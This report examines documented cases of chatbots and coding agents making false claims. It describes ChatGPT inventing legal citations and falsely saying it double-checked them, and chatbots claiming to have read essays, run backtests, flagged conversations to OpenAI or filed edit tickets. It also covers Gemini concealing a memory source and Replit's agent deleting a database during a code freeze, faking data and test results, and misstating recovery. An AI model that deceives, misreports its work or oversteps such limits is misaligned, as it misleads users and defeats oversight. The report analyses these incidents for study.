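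The other invented opinions had similar faults. *Miller v. United Airlines* applied a treaty on international flights to a real crash on a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. It also mentioned a 1992 United bankruptcy, but Castel found no public record of one. *Petersen v. Iran Air* confused the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cited itself as a precedent.

### How the opinions reached the court

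The dates matter because Schwartz's two accounts place his questions to ChatGPT at different points among them.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | LoDuca files the answer to Avianca's motion, which cites the invented decisions |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers reply that they cannot find most of the cited cases |
| 11 and 12 April | Castel orders LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions |
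| 25 April | LoDuca files an affidavit with the invented opinions attached |
| 4 May | Castel issues an order to show cause, which requires LoDuca to explain why the court should not punish him |
| 25 May | Schwartz admits in an affidavit that the cases came from ChatGPT and attaches the undated screenshots |
| 6 June | Schwartz gives his revised account in a declaration |
| 8 June | Castel questions both lawyers at a hearing |
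| 22 June | Castel imposes a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm |

In its reply of 15 March, Avianca raised its objection with the court, not with ChatGPT. Schwartz testified that when he read the reply, he thought ChatGPT must be finding *Varghese* somewhere. "Maybe it's unpublished," he recalled thinking. "Maybe it was appealed." He also testified that he had searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. Castel could not tell whether he searched before the 1 March filing or only before the 25 April affidavit, but either way Schwartz knew the search had failed before he sent the court another document that relied on the case.

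When Castel ordered copies, Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which produced partial texts of six invented decisions. He found two others on Fastcase, both real. LoDuca stated in his affidavit that he could not locate the ninth, *Zicherman*, and gave no explanation. Maulsby and colleagues write in their memorandum that ChatGPT had supplied an excerpt of *Zicherman* too, but the memorandum does not show why Schwartz passed on the other excerpts and not that one.

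The affidavit described the attached texts as "only what is made available by online database", without naming the database. Willison pointed out in a blog post on 27 May, *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), that five of the attachments were scanned screenshots with a small down arrow from ChatGPT's page still visible.

### "Is varghese a real case"

The screenshots that Schwartz attached to his affidavit of 25 May show three questions he typed on a phone. Willison's post includes the text of the questions.

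Schwartz first asked, "Is varghese a real case". ChatGPT answered yes and gave the full citation again. He then asked, "What is your source". ChatGPT apologized for "the confusion earlier", although its previous reply in the screenshots had shown no confusion. It said it had found "upon double-checking" that the case "does indeed exist" and was on databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. Finally, Schwartz asked whether the other cases it had provided were fake. ChatGPT replied that they were real and that he could find them in the same two databases.

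This exchange meets all three conditions for a case. Court records showed that the decisions did not exist. Schwartz questioned the claim by asking "Is varghese a real case", and ChatGPT maintained it in each of its replies. The screenshots are headed "Tolling Montreal Convention Statute", and the last question refers to cases that ChatGPT had already provided, so Schwartz was probably writing in the conversation he had used for his research, with the invented citations still in the context.

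ChatGPT repeated its false claim in its first reply and added two more falsehoods in its second. One was that it had double-checked. Willison objected that this is "not something it can do", and nothing in the exchange suggests that the chatbot had looked anything up. The other was that Westlaw and LexisNexis held the case. Castel wrote in his order of 4 May that neither did, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*. The firm subscribed to neither database, so Schwartz could not check the claim from his desk, but he later acknowledged that he could have used them at a bar association library.

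Schwartz pressed ChatGPT much less than the users who argued about the date or about Maduro. He asked three short questions and, in the screenshots, offered no evidence. He did not tell ChatGPT that Avianca's lawyers had failed to find the cases, or paste in any of Castel's orders. The exhibit therefore shows how ChatGPT answered simple questions about its own citation, but not whether it would have maintained the claim if shown a contrary statement from the court's clerk. ChatGPT had retracted nothing by the time Schwartz stopped asking questions.

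Schwartz wanted to share the blame, so his screenshots deserve some suspicion. But he filed them under oath in a lawsuit with an active opponent, and Castel accepted that ChatGPT had given these answers and attached them to his order. Willison had seen similar claims of double-checking from ChatGPT and from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The wording is about as well established as that of any reply in this report, but the date is less certain.

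### When did Schwartz ask?

In his *Affidavit* of 25 May, Schwartz (2023) swore that ChatGPT had provided the opinions and had "assured the reliability" of its content. He attached the screenshots as excerpts from his queries and said he had relied on a source that "has revealed itself to be unreliable". The obvious reading is that he became worried, asked ChatGPT, received its assurance and then gave the cases to the court. Castel wrote that the affidavit "strongly suggested" that Schwartz had questioned ChatGPT before the filing of 1 March or that of 25 April.

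Willison's post, written two days after the affidavit, follows roughly that order, with Avianca and the court challenging the cases before the lawyers asked ChatGPT if they were real and it answered yes. This version still makes the best warning, because in it a lawyer asks the right question and gets a false answer. But Willison wrote the post before Schwartz revised his account, and Willison said that parts of the story didn't make sense to him.

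In his declaration of 6 June, excerpted at length on The Volokh Conspiracy, Schwartz said he asked ChatGPT the questions after the order of 4 May. He wrote that the order "caused me to have doubts", so he asked about *Varghese*, which by then he "highly suspected" was not real. He wrote that the answer "confirmed my suspicion" that ChatGPT was producing text without regard for the truth. He added that the court already had the cases when he asked.

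The affidavit and the declaration differ on how the same three ChatGPT replies affected Schwartz. The affidavit suggests that ChatGPT's assurance helped persuade him to rely on invented cases. According to the declaration, he already doubted the cases, the assurance made him doubt ChatGPT more, and it came too late to affect either filing.

His lawyers' memorandum contains both versions, so it does not resolve the conflict. In their account of the facts, Maulsby and colleagues placed the questions after 4 May, when Schwartz "understood" that *Varghese* did not exist. They wrote that he asked the questions to show how far ChatGPT would go to mislead him. But in the introduction they wrote that he had no idea the cases were invented even when Avianca objected, and that ChatGPT "even assured him the cases were real". Later, arguing that he had not acted in bad faith, they wrote that he "did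 not think he needed to doubt this assurance" at the time, although he would have had reason to doubt it if he already knew that *Varghese* did not exist.

Schwartz may have asked twice and kept screenshots of only one exchange. Lee's hearing notes, which are not an official transcript, contain a hint of this. When Castel asked about Avianca's objection, Schwartz answered, "I figured I'd go back - but I continued to be duped by Chat GPT." Castel stopped him before he explained what he had gone back to ask, and Schwartz may have meant the copies he requested in April. The declaration also describes ChatGPT as "again" responding that *Varghese* existed, which could refer to an earlier assurance or just to the original citation. Neither remark amounts to evidence of a second exchange.

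Castel never decided when Schwartz had asked. He found that Schwartz's "shifting and contradictory explanations" damaged his credibility and supported a finding of bad faith. He also rejected Schwartz's claim that he could not have imagined before 4 May that the cases were fake. By then Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, had understood from the April orders that the court couldn't find the cases, and had failed to find *Varghese* himself. OpenAI's server records could presumably have dated the messages, but Castel mentions no such records.

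The exhibits therefore prove that ChatGPT gave false assurances, but not that those assurances led to either filing. The invented citations certainly did, because without them the lawyers would have had nothing to file. Inventing a case and later vouching for it are separate errors, and only the first demonstrably misled anyone in *Mata*. Even if Schwartz did ask in March or April, the assurance was only one influence among several. He had cited opinions he had not read in full and had ignored at least one failed search.

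Maulsby and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT "doubled-down" when Schwartz asked for its source, and Lee records a lawyer for Schwartz telling the court that the program "doubled down and kept lying to him". Judge Castel used the same expression about Schwartz and LoDuca, so someone who sees it in an account of the judgment could easily conclude that he had blamed the chatbot for persisting. He found that ChatGPT had fabricated the opinions, but most of his order concerns what the lawyers did afterwards, including LoDuca's false statement that he needed more time because he was on vacation.

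### A judge's test in South Africa

In a South African case, *Mavundla v MEC: Department of Co-Operative Government and Traditional Affairs KwaZulu-Natal*, the court itself questioned the chatbot. Philani Mavundla, a mayor, wanted to appeal against an earlier ruling, and his lawyers cited nine cases. Two researchers at the court could find only two of them, according to Moonstone's *AI in legal research under scrutiny after fake case citations*.

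On 18 September 2024 the judge, Elsja-Marie Bezuidenhout, asked for copies of the cases. The lawyer in court could not name the law journals she had relied on and denied using ChatGPT, according to GroundUp's *Lawyers in deep trouble for using AI to draft court papers*. The judge paused the hearing so the firm could fetch the cases from the court library. The firm's owner then told her that the librarian wanted payment for copies, "which he was not willing to do". She gave him another chance to produce the cases, either from the printed law reports or from SAFLII, a website that publishes judgments for free.

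The judge also used ChatGPT to check one of the citations, according to the German broadcaster DW. *The Dangerous Allure of AI-Generated Legal Citations*, a law firm's commentary on familylaws.co.za, reports that ChatGPT confirmed the case, which did not exist. DW says the judge discovered through this check that many of the cases were missing from recognized legal databases. DW seems to confuse the ChatGPT check with the researchers' search, since only the latter could have shown what the databases held.

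According to the commentary, the judge asked ChatGPT about a citation and it gave a false answer. Unlike in *Mata*, ChatGPT had not made the claim earlier in the conversation, and the judge is not reported to have challenged its reply. The episode therefore fails the third condition and does not count as insisting. It is also uncertain whether ChatGPT invented the case. The lawyer denied using ChatGPT, and *South African lawyers in big trouble for using AI to draft court* (Broughton, 2025) mentions both "Google" and artificial intelligence as the alleged sources.

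*Mavundla* is still useful evidence about checking cases with a chatbot. Schwartz probably asked in a conversation full of ChatGPT's own false statements, which could have made a "yes" more likely. The judge had no such history with the chatbot and no reason to want the case to exist, yet the chatbot reportedly said an invented decision was real. This is a single answer known from a secondhand account, so it shows that such errors can happen in a new conversation, but not how often.

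On 8 January 2025 the judge ordered the firm itself to pay the costs of the two September hearings. She also had a copy of her judgment sent to the Legal Practice Council, the profession's regulator, for investigation, according to the law firm Michalsons.

### Why such questions rarely reach a judgment

Judges seldom need to know whether a lawyer asked the chatbot to confirm a case. The lawyer who files a citation is responsible for checking it, so a chatbot's assurance is at most a partial excuse. Castel learned of ChatGPT's replies because Schwartz offered them in his defense. In *Mavundla* the lawyer denied using a chatbot, so the court had no conversation to examine.

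Court records don't show the exchanges in which a lawyer asked whether a case was real, the chatbot retracted it, and the lawyer deleted the citation. Lawyers who never asked do appear in judgments, but there is no exchange to report. Informal reports have the same gap. In May 2023, law professor Dennis Crouch reported hearing from a partner at a large firm that at least two junior lawyers there had sent memos with fake citations. Willison quotes Crouch's message, which doesn't mention whether either lawyer had asked a chatbot to confirm the cases.

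For these reasons, court records can establish what a chatbot wrote on one occasion but show little about how often chatbots call invented cases real. The number of judgments about invented citations doesn't measure this either, because it counts filings that somebody caught, regardless of what the lawyer and the chatbot wrote to each other beforehand.

### Why asking the same chatbot is not a check

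Schwartz could not reliably check whether *Varghese* was real by asking ChatGPT, because it was likely to say yes even if the case was invented. ChatGPT generated its answer the same way it had generated the case, by computing likely next words, and it had no list of Eleventh Circuit decisions to consult. Whatever in its training had led it to invent the case also made it likely to confirm it, and the detailed account already in the conversation also favored a "yes".

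Willison thinks the chatbot said it had double-checked because its training data probably contain many conversations in which someone asks "are you sure?" and the other person replies that they have double-checked. A model trained on such conversations would produce the words that usually follow a check, whether or not one took place. This is a guess, since he had not seen the data, but it fits the reply, which states the result of a check without showing any sign that one was done.

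Bayes' rule shows how little a user learns from a chatbot's assurance that a case is real. Suppose, with invented figures, that a citation is equally likely to be real or fake, and that a chatbot answers "yes, it is real" for 95% of real cases and 80% of fake ones. A "yes" then raises the probability that the case is real from 50% to only about 54%. Suppose instead that the user searches a database that holds 99% of real decisions and no fake ones. If the search finds nothing, the probability drops from 50% to about 1%, so the empty result is much stronger evidence than the chatbot's answer, however confident that answer sounds.

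Asking again adds even less, because the second answer has the same source as the first. The answer may also change for no good reason. On 27 May 2023, Willison asked ChatGPT several times for a summary of *Varghese*. It sometimes wrote a realistic one and sometimes apologized that it could not find any information about the case.

A new conversation removes the false statements from the context, which helped in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. But a model can work out the answers to their questions, such as whether one number divides another. To tell whether an appeals court decided a certain case in 2019, it must have learned this in training or look it up. In *Mavundla*, a new conversation apparently did not help.

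Even a retraction would not have proved that the case was invented, because "I apologize, that case does not exist" might be a sycophantic reply about a real decision. A lawyer who trusted it could drop a valid authority. Someone still has to search for the decision, whichever answer the chatbot gives.

Chatbots that search the web can help check whether a case is real if the user opens the results instead of relying on the chatbot's summary. Finding the case's name online is not enough, because pages about a fake case can also appear in the results. Castel attached the full text of the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order, and many articles have discussed it since, so a search for the name now finds plenty of pages. The user has to check whether the court, or a publisher that collects its decisions, has that case under that number.

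Avianca's lawyers searched Westlaw for the citations and found no such decisions. They then entered the docket numbers from the supposed opinions into PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, which returned different cases. Castel ran his own search and had the Eleventh Circuit's clerk look for the party's name. None of these checks depended on how convincing the opinion sounded or on anything ChatGPT had generated about it. Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese* and found nothing, but he assumed that the search had missed it.

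## Chatbots that claimed to have read, run or reported something

ChatGPT told Steven Schwartz that it had double-checked *Varghese*. Anyone with access to Westlaw could find out whether the case existed, but it was much harder to find out whether ChatGPT had checked anything, because that claim was about its own behavior. Other systems have falsely claimed to have read essays, tested trading strategies, alerted their developer or passed a user's suggestions to staff.

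To open a web page or send a message, a model must write a request in a set format, which separate software then carries out. If the developer has not connected that software, or the model does not write the request, no page is opened and no message is sent, but the model can still write "I've sent it". Most of the claims below describe work that never took place, though agents that control files and databases also misreport their work, sometimes after destroying data.

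### Essays, documents and trading results

In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, Guinzburg (2025) published what she described as unedited screenshots of a conversation with ChatGPT. She had asked it to help her choose several of her essays to link in a letter to an agent. According to a blogger who reposted her introduction with a summary, ChatGPT quoted lines she had not written and appeared to open links that did not work. She began to wonder whether ChatGPT was reading the essays, and it eventually became obvious that it was not.

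Guinzburg could recognize a false quotation because she had written the essays. People often ask a chatbot about a document because they have not read it, so they would have little reason to doubt an invented line. Anyone could use a broken link as a test. If a chatbot comments in detail on a page that nobody can open, it is not describing what it found there, but may be guessing from the words in the web address.

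OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, drew similar complaints. It told one user that reading some documents had taken a whole weekend, when it had taken 36 seconds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected other users' reactions in *o3 Is a Lying Liar* and complained that the model "just says things", many of them untrue. One user he quotes said working with o3 felt more like delegating than prompting, and that this made its reasoning and its hallucinations harder to trace. Because o3 can search the web and run programs, a false claim that it has done so is easier to believe.

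*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, contains more examples, drawn from screenshots and shared conversations on the social network X in which an AI system seemed to deceive or disobey its user. In one, a system gave a user the results of backtests, which apply a trading strategy to past data to see how it would have performed. The results included win rates, profits and losses, and specific dates. The system later admitted that it had never run a backtest on the user's data and had invented the figures "to sound authoritative".

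The user could test the figures by running the strategy on the same data, but had no way to test the stated motive.

Another agent sent its user alerts about posts that were supposedly going viral. It invented the view counts, engagement figures and links without querying a database or opening a browser. When the user caught this, the agent promised to stop, but the false alerts continued.

A third user asked an agent running on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to start a copy of Claude Opus. The agent failed, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours, making up capabilities and stories about its work, before it admitted that it wasn't Opus. Text replies don't reliably identify the model that wrote them, so a user in this position would have to check account records, which should show whether Opus was used during those hours.

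### Allan Brooks and the reports to OpenAI

In 2025 Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada, came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula with unlimited potential. Nolan (2025), in *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, an article in Fortune's Chinese edition, describes how ChatGPT encouraged this belief over 300 hours and a million words. ChatGPT also led him to think that the technology the world depends on was in imminent danger and that the world's fate rested on what he did next.

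Brooks had no history of mental illness, and he had good reason to trust ChatGPT. According to the *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he had used it since 2023 to draft emails and help with work, and it had been useful for nearly two years. This is only one side's account, but it is easy to believe, since millions of people use ChatGPT the same way.

He repeatedly asked ChatGPT to confirm that the discovery was real, and it reassured him more than fifty times, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, a group that includes several psychiatrists. At one point he asked, "You're not just hyping me up, right". The reassurances that followed his doubts count as insisting because a mathematician could have checked the formula.

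In the disputes about the date, the user wanted the chatbot to admit its error, so a sycophantic chatbot would have given in. But Brooks's questions, such as "You're not just hyping me up, right", expressed doubt while also inviting the chatbot to dismiss it, so the chatbot agreed with him by maintaining its false claim.

Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT also repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. This became known in October 2025, when Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published his analysis of the full chats.

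A chatbot can alert its developer only if the developer has given it a way to do so. OpenAI can look at conversations through its own systems, but that doesn't mean the model can start a review by writing that it has. Someone who believes that OpenAI's staff already have the conversation has less reason to contact them directly, and may take their silence to mean they found nothing wrong.

The claim about OpenAI counts as insisting only where ChatGPT repeated it after Brooks had questioned it.

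Brooks stopped believing in the formula after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini. Asking a second chatbot is unreliable, since Gemini has made plenty of false claims too. But it worked better for Brooks than for the blogger who relayed Claude's criticism to ChatGPT during the dispute about Maduro, perhaps because Brooks only had to convince himself.

Gemini could not have told Brooks whether a report had reached OpenAI, because it had no access to OpenAI's systems. Finding out took someone who knew how the company worked and was willing to read the entire record. A million words take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so few conversations will be examined this closely. Adler is a critic of the AI companies, which is a reason to want confirmation from OpenAI's own records, and Brooks's lawsuit might eventually produce them.

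### Grok's imaginary review queue

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. It opened in 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) found that people can suggest changes but only Grok edits the site, and that Grok was increasingly submitting the suggestions too.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a user who submitted edits in conversations with Grok. Over several months, Grok described internal review queues, ticket numbers, waiting times of 48 to 72 hours, ways to escalate a request to human teams, and a process for publishing the edits. The researchers write that no such systems existed or were accessible to Grok. When the user confronted it, Grok admitted that it had misrepresented the situation throughout.

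The user had concluded that nothing submitted in the Grok chats was connected to a review. On 5 January 2026, the user wrote "I got played" in a post on X, which Common Dreams quoted.

The story was believable partly because Grokipedia did let users suggest edits, though on the site and not in the chat. The waiting times also delayed any check. If a chatbot says that staff will review a request within 72 hours, the user has no reason to be suspicious until then. After that, an unchanged page could mean that the staff were late or had rejected the edit. Even if the page did change, there could be another reason, since Grok edits the site all the time.

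Grok's admission is weak evidence by itself, but the finding that only Grok edits Grokipedia independently supports the central point that no team of people was preparing the user's changes for publication.

The user went further and wrote that Grok was "clearly programmed like that", which doesn't follow from the evidence. Customer service messages contain ticket numbers and promises of a reply within 72 hours, and a model trained on enough of them can produce both even if nobody at xAI planned it.

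The case also does not clearly count as insisting, even though the deception lasted for months. According to the study, Grok kept adding to a false story until the user confronted it, then admitted that the story was false. It would have been insisting if the user had expressed doubts earlier and Grok had answered with a new ticket number, but the study reports only the final confrontation.

Someone who checked an edit in Grokipedia's own records months later could also have found wrong information. Lawfare later examined 34,519 Grokipedia pages with a total of 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision dated within the previous three months. It also found that many edits once listed as accepted now appeared as rejected. A mass rewrite on 14 March seems to have removed the passages that the suggestions referred to, and the site then relabeled the suggestions with the message "Highlighted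 section not found." All this happened after the user's post, so it does not explain what Grok had said.

### From a post on X to an incident

*Scheming in the wild* relies on posts rather than an interview with the Grok user or xAI's records. The posts all mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a shared conversation, and contained words that suggested deception or a shocked reaction. A cheap language model discarded most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behavior. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the user or developer.

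A post had to score at least 5, which required clear evidence and a judgment that a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than ordinary ones, such as a simple error. Claude was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt and to filter out jokes, promotions and other posts likely to contain forgeries.

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Claude's agreement with the experts' joint scores was 0.77. Claude could therefore score posts about as consistently as a person, but the agreement doesn't show whether the posts were true. All three judged the same screenshots, so a convincing forgery could have fooled them all.

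Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some reports may be inauthentic, and suggest contacting the people who posted them when accuracy matters. They compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report their own reactions to medicines. Such reports can reveal a problem worth investigating, but a single report does not prove the medicine caused the reaction.

The Grok user's post included an image, which is easier to fake than a shared link. Common Dreams quotes the study's description of the case in full, so it does not independently confirm the study's account, but it does add the user's own post. The study's description may not preserve Grok's words, because the researchers used an AI system to help summarize the posts. The phrase "sustained misrepresentation" could come from Grok, the summary or the researchers.

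### A memory that Gemini called an inference

A system can also deny something it did. In another incident from the study, Gemini answered a question with the words "Since you've worked with Alembic", referring to a tool that programmers use to change the structure of a database. When the user asked how it knew this, Gemini replied that it had simply worked it out. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, Gemini had drawn on stored information about the user.

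Many programmers use Alembic, so the answer was plausible. The user had reason to reject it only because the interface showed some of Gemini's reasoning, which included the line "It's clear that I cannot divulge the source of my knowledge". Without that text, the user would have had to search the conversation for mentions of Alembic and wonder whether some other remark had revealed it.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe this as a deliberate plan to conceal the source. The LavX News account that reported it said Gemini's logs contained "instructions to hide it". If so, the secrecy began with whoever wrote the instructions, and Gemini was following them. "I cannot divulge" sounds as if Gemini was obeying a rule, but the published fragment does not include that rule.

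The episode does not meet the definition of a case, because Gemini's first statement was true and it made the false one only in reply to the user's question. The study warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, so the line about not divulging the source is better evidence that this text appeared in the reasoning than of what Gemini was trying to do.

### Deception or improvisation?

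The study classifies the Grok, Kimi, Gemini and backtest incidents as "strategic deception", which it defines as misleading a person or another agent to achieve a goal at odds with what the user or developer wants. In several of these incidents, however, the system does not seem to have gained anything from the false claim, so it is unclear what the goal was.

The clearest example is o3's claim that it had spent a weekend reading. The user would have been happier with the truth, which was that it took 36 seconds. But a person given the same documents might have needed a weekend and said so. A model that has learned to write like a human worker could add this detail with no aim beyond producing a natural reply. Grok's ticket numbers fit the same explanation, because a real support desk would have issued them.

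The invented backtests are harder to explain this way. They made the system look more capable than it was, and the user presumably preferred figures to an admission that there were none. Training could reward such claims if the people who rate a model's answers prefer a result to a refusal and do not check whether the result is real. The model would then tend to deceive without planning to.

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by collecting many false claims of action and counting how many made the system look good. Improvisation should also produce many useless or embarrassing claims, like the weekend of reading, whereas strategic deception should produce mostly claims that help the system achieve its goal. Posts on X cannot settle this, because people are more likely to share a shocking deception than a pointless one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that scheming is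 difficult to establish in any individual incident, and that the line between failing to follow instructions and pursuing a different goal is blurred.

The distinction affects how the problem should be fixed, but it matters little to a user waiting for a reply from a team that does not exist.

### Why the chat cannot settle the question

A user can check a chatbot's claim about the year against a calendar, but when a chatbot says that it sent a message, the evidence is on a server that the user cannot see. Asking the chatbot whether it really sent the message means relying on the same system that made the claim, as did asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

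Asking for proof can make matters worse, because it can prompt the model to supply details that make its claim more convincing. The Grok user heard about ticket numbers, and the backtest user received specific dates. A real support desk would also give a ticket number, so the number helps only if the user can look it up outside the chat.

A chatbot is also an unreliable source on its own abilities. The developer's instructions, which users normally cannot read, may list the tools it can use. If they do not mention a way of contacting staff, the chatbot has to answer questions about it from its training text, which may describe other products, earlier versions or human employees. If a user asks whether it can forward a message to the team, a "yes" may therefore be only a guess.

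Some products show a label or panel when the model searches the web or runs a program. If a chatbot claims to have run code and no panel appeared, there is good reason to doubt the claim. But displays differ between products, and a panel shows that the software ran something without confirming that the chatbot reported the result correctly.

The most useful question is what the action would have changed outside the conversation.

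| Claimed action | What a user could look for |
|---|---|
| Reading an essay | Quotations that actually appear in the essay |
| Running a backtest | The same figures when somebody runs the strategy again on the same data |
| Finding viral posts | Links that open and lead to the posts described |
| Starting another company's model | Usage recorded on the account with that company |
| Submitting an edit to an encyclopedia | An entry in the site's own list of suggestions |
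| Flagging a conversation to the developer | Confirmation from the developer's staff |

The last of these checks is the hardest for a user to make. A company can review a conversation without telling the user, so hearing nothing does not prove the claim was false. The user has to contact the company and hope a person answers.

A user can also test a chatbot with a trap, such as a broken link or a question about a chapter the document does not contain. If the chatbot describes the missing chapter, its answers about the document are unreliable. If it notices the trap, that is weaker evidence that its answers are reliable, because it may have read one file and not the next.

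Believing a false admission can also cause problems. A chatbot with a working message tool, if accused of not sending a message, might apologize even though the message had gone out. A user who believed the apology might then send it again.

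## Coding agents that misreported deleted data and failed commands

In July 2025, within days of each other, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database and Google's Gemini CLI lost a folder of a product manager's files. Both agents then wrote confessions that news sites quoted widely. Unlike OpenAI's o3, which had described running code that it never ran, these agents did run commands, which can leave traces in logs, databases and folders. But their users published only part of what happened, and neither incident clearly shows an agent maintaining a false report after its user objected.

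### Nine days with Replit's agent

Replit is a California company that lets people build software on its website by describing what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. An AI agent writes the code, runs it and manages the app's database. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the SaaStr community for business software companies, spent about 100 hours using the agent to build an app around a database of business contacts. He posted about the work on X as he went. According to The Stack, the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

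Serious trouble began on 17 July, Lemkin's Day 8. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes him complaining that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day". He wrote that it had invented data and reports to hide bugs and lied about a unit test, a small program that checks whether one part of the code works. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he then had the agent write an apology email and found lies or half-truths in that too.

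Invented data can make a broken app appear to work. If the code that fetches a list of companies fails, an agent can fill the page with made-up companies, and the user sees what looks like a complete list. A false test result can do more harm, because users normally find such problems through tests.

Lemkin also imposed a "code and action freeze", meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission. According to SaaStr's account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. On 18 July Lemkin reported that it had deleted the database anyway, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

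The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context. The agent still had permission to change the database, so the software didn't block commands that broke the freeze. The app also used one database for both testing and live records. SaaStr accepts some of the blame for this because nobody there had realized it.

When Lemkin found the database gone, he asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said it had. In replies quoted by Tom's Hardware, it called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of what it had done, it gave itself 95 out of 100.

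The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. According to his post, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Both claims were false. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote. LatestLY dates the post to 18 July, while 80 Level dates the recovery to the day after the deletion.

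Reports also disagree about who restored the data. Gizmodo and Fortune (2025) say Lemkin recovered it himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog, credits Replit. Both accounts may describe the same event, since Lemkin was using a feature that Replit had built.

### What the press reports merged

SFist (2025) wrote that the agent tried to hide the deletion "by fabricating reports and user data". The order of Lemkin's posts does not support this, because he complained about the invented data and reports on 17 July and about the deletion on 18 July. However, the posts show only when he noticed each problem, so the deletion could have happened earlier than he realized. Replit's server records would show the actual order.

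Lemkin and SaaStr contributed to the confusion, along with the press. Gizmodo quotes Lemkin's post about the deletion, which says that the agent "hid and lied about it", and SaaStr later wrote that the agent had tried to conceal what it had done. By contrast, Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* link the fake data to the bugs, as Lemkin had on 17 July.

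The table separates the deletion from the false statements and gives the published evidence on whether the agent maintained each one after an objection.

| What the agent did or claimed | Was it false? | Did the agent maintain it after an objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Presented invented data and reports | Yes, according to Lemkin | Possibly, but no published exchange shows it |
| Misreported a unit test | Yes, according to Lemkin | Possibly, but no published exchange shows it |
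| Deleted the database | This was an action, not a claim | The agent conceded it when Lemkin asked |
| Said rollback did not cover databases | Yes, because rollback restored the data | Lemkin seems to have believed it |
| Said it had destroyed every version | Yes, because a version survived | Lemkin seems to have believed it |

The false reports of 17 July are the most likely to have involved insisting. Lemkin described a whole day of deception, and a user who accuses an agent of inventing data has objected. If the agent replied that the data were real, the exchange would meet all three conditions. The apology email might also qualify if Lemkin had already challenged any of the falsehoods it contained.

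The false claims about recovery are much better established, since the restored database disproved them. But the third condition requires a reply written after an objection, and The Stack notes that Lemkin seemed to accept what the agent told him. He may have asked more than once, which would explain why he reported both a general claim about the feature and a specific one about his own data. The Stack also notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The incident may therefore include a qualifying case, but the published record does not prove it.

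### Was it a cover-up?

The argument for calling it a cover-up is that the false statements worked together, and an employee who had done the same would struggle to convince anyone that they were honest mistakes. By Lemkin's account, the agent hid bugs on 17 July behind invented data and a false test result. A day later it had deleted the database, and he said that it hid this too. It then told him that recovery was impossible, a claim that SaaStr wrote "nearly prevented data recovery".

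The agent's answer about the deletion is the main evidence that it did not insist on a falsehood. When Lemkin asked directly, the agent conceded everything in his question. His wording, "So you deleted our entire database", suggests that he was responding to something the agent had just told him. The agent may have failed to report the deletion promptly, but no published reply shows it denying the deletion.

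The claims about recovery also made the damage look worse than it was, while someone covering up a mistake would more likely say the data were safe. 80 Level quotes Lemkin asking why Replit had "lied" and why it did not know how its own feature worked. If the agent did not know, its claim about the feature was a mistake, not a lie.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a similar explanation in his reply of 20 July, writing that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. The Stack found that Replit's public quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reverses "any database changes". But an agent without that guide in its context would have had to guess from its training, which covers many database systems that cannot undo a deletion without a backup.

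This explains the agent's claim that rollback did not cover databases better than its claim that it had destroyed every version. The second claim was about the agent's own actions, so it could be checked without a manual. It is an unusual fabricated claim of action, because the agent took responsibility for damage it had not done. The agent may have reasoned that if Replit kept no other copies, deleting the database had destroyed every version.

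Lemkin's posts give some support to the charge that the agent concealed bugs, though they are one user's summary. The charge that it concealed the deletion is much weaker, and its false claims about recovery look more like ignorance than concealment. Gizmodo reported that Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", which would be the place to list the commands and when they were run.

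### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and did not dispute that it had happened. The main fix was to separate the development database, which an agent can use for testing, from the production database, which holds the live app's records. SaaStr says Replit restricted the agent to the development side by default and planned to move existing apps to the same setup. This protects live data even if the agent ignores an instruction, because the agent no longer has the access needed to delete it.

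Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation so that it could tell users about rollback instead of guessing. Masad said backups already existed and a user could restore an entire project with one click. According to NDTV, he offered Lemkin a refund and said Replit was developing a mode for planning with the agent without it changing the code.

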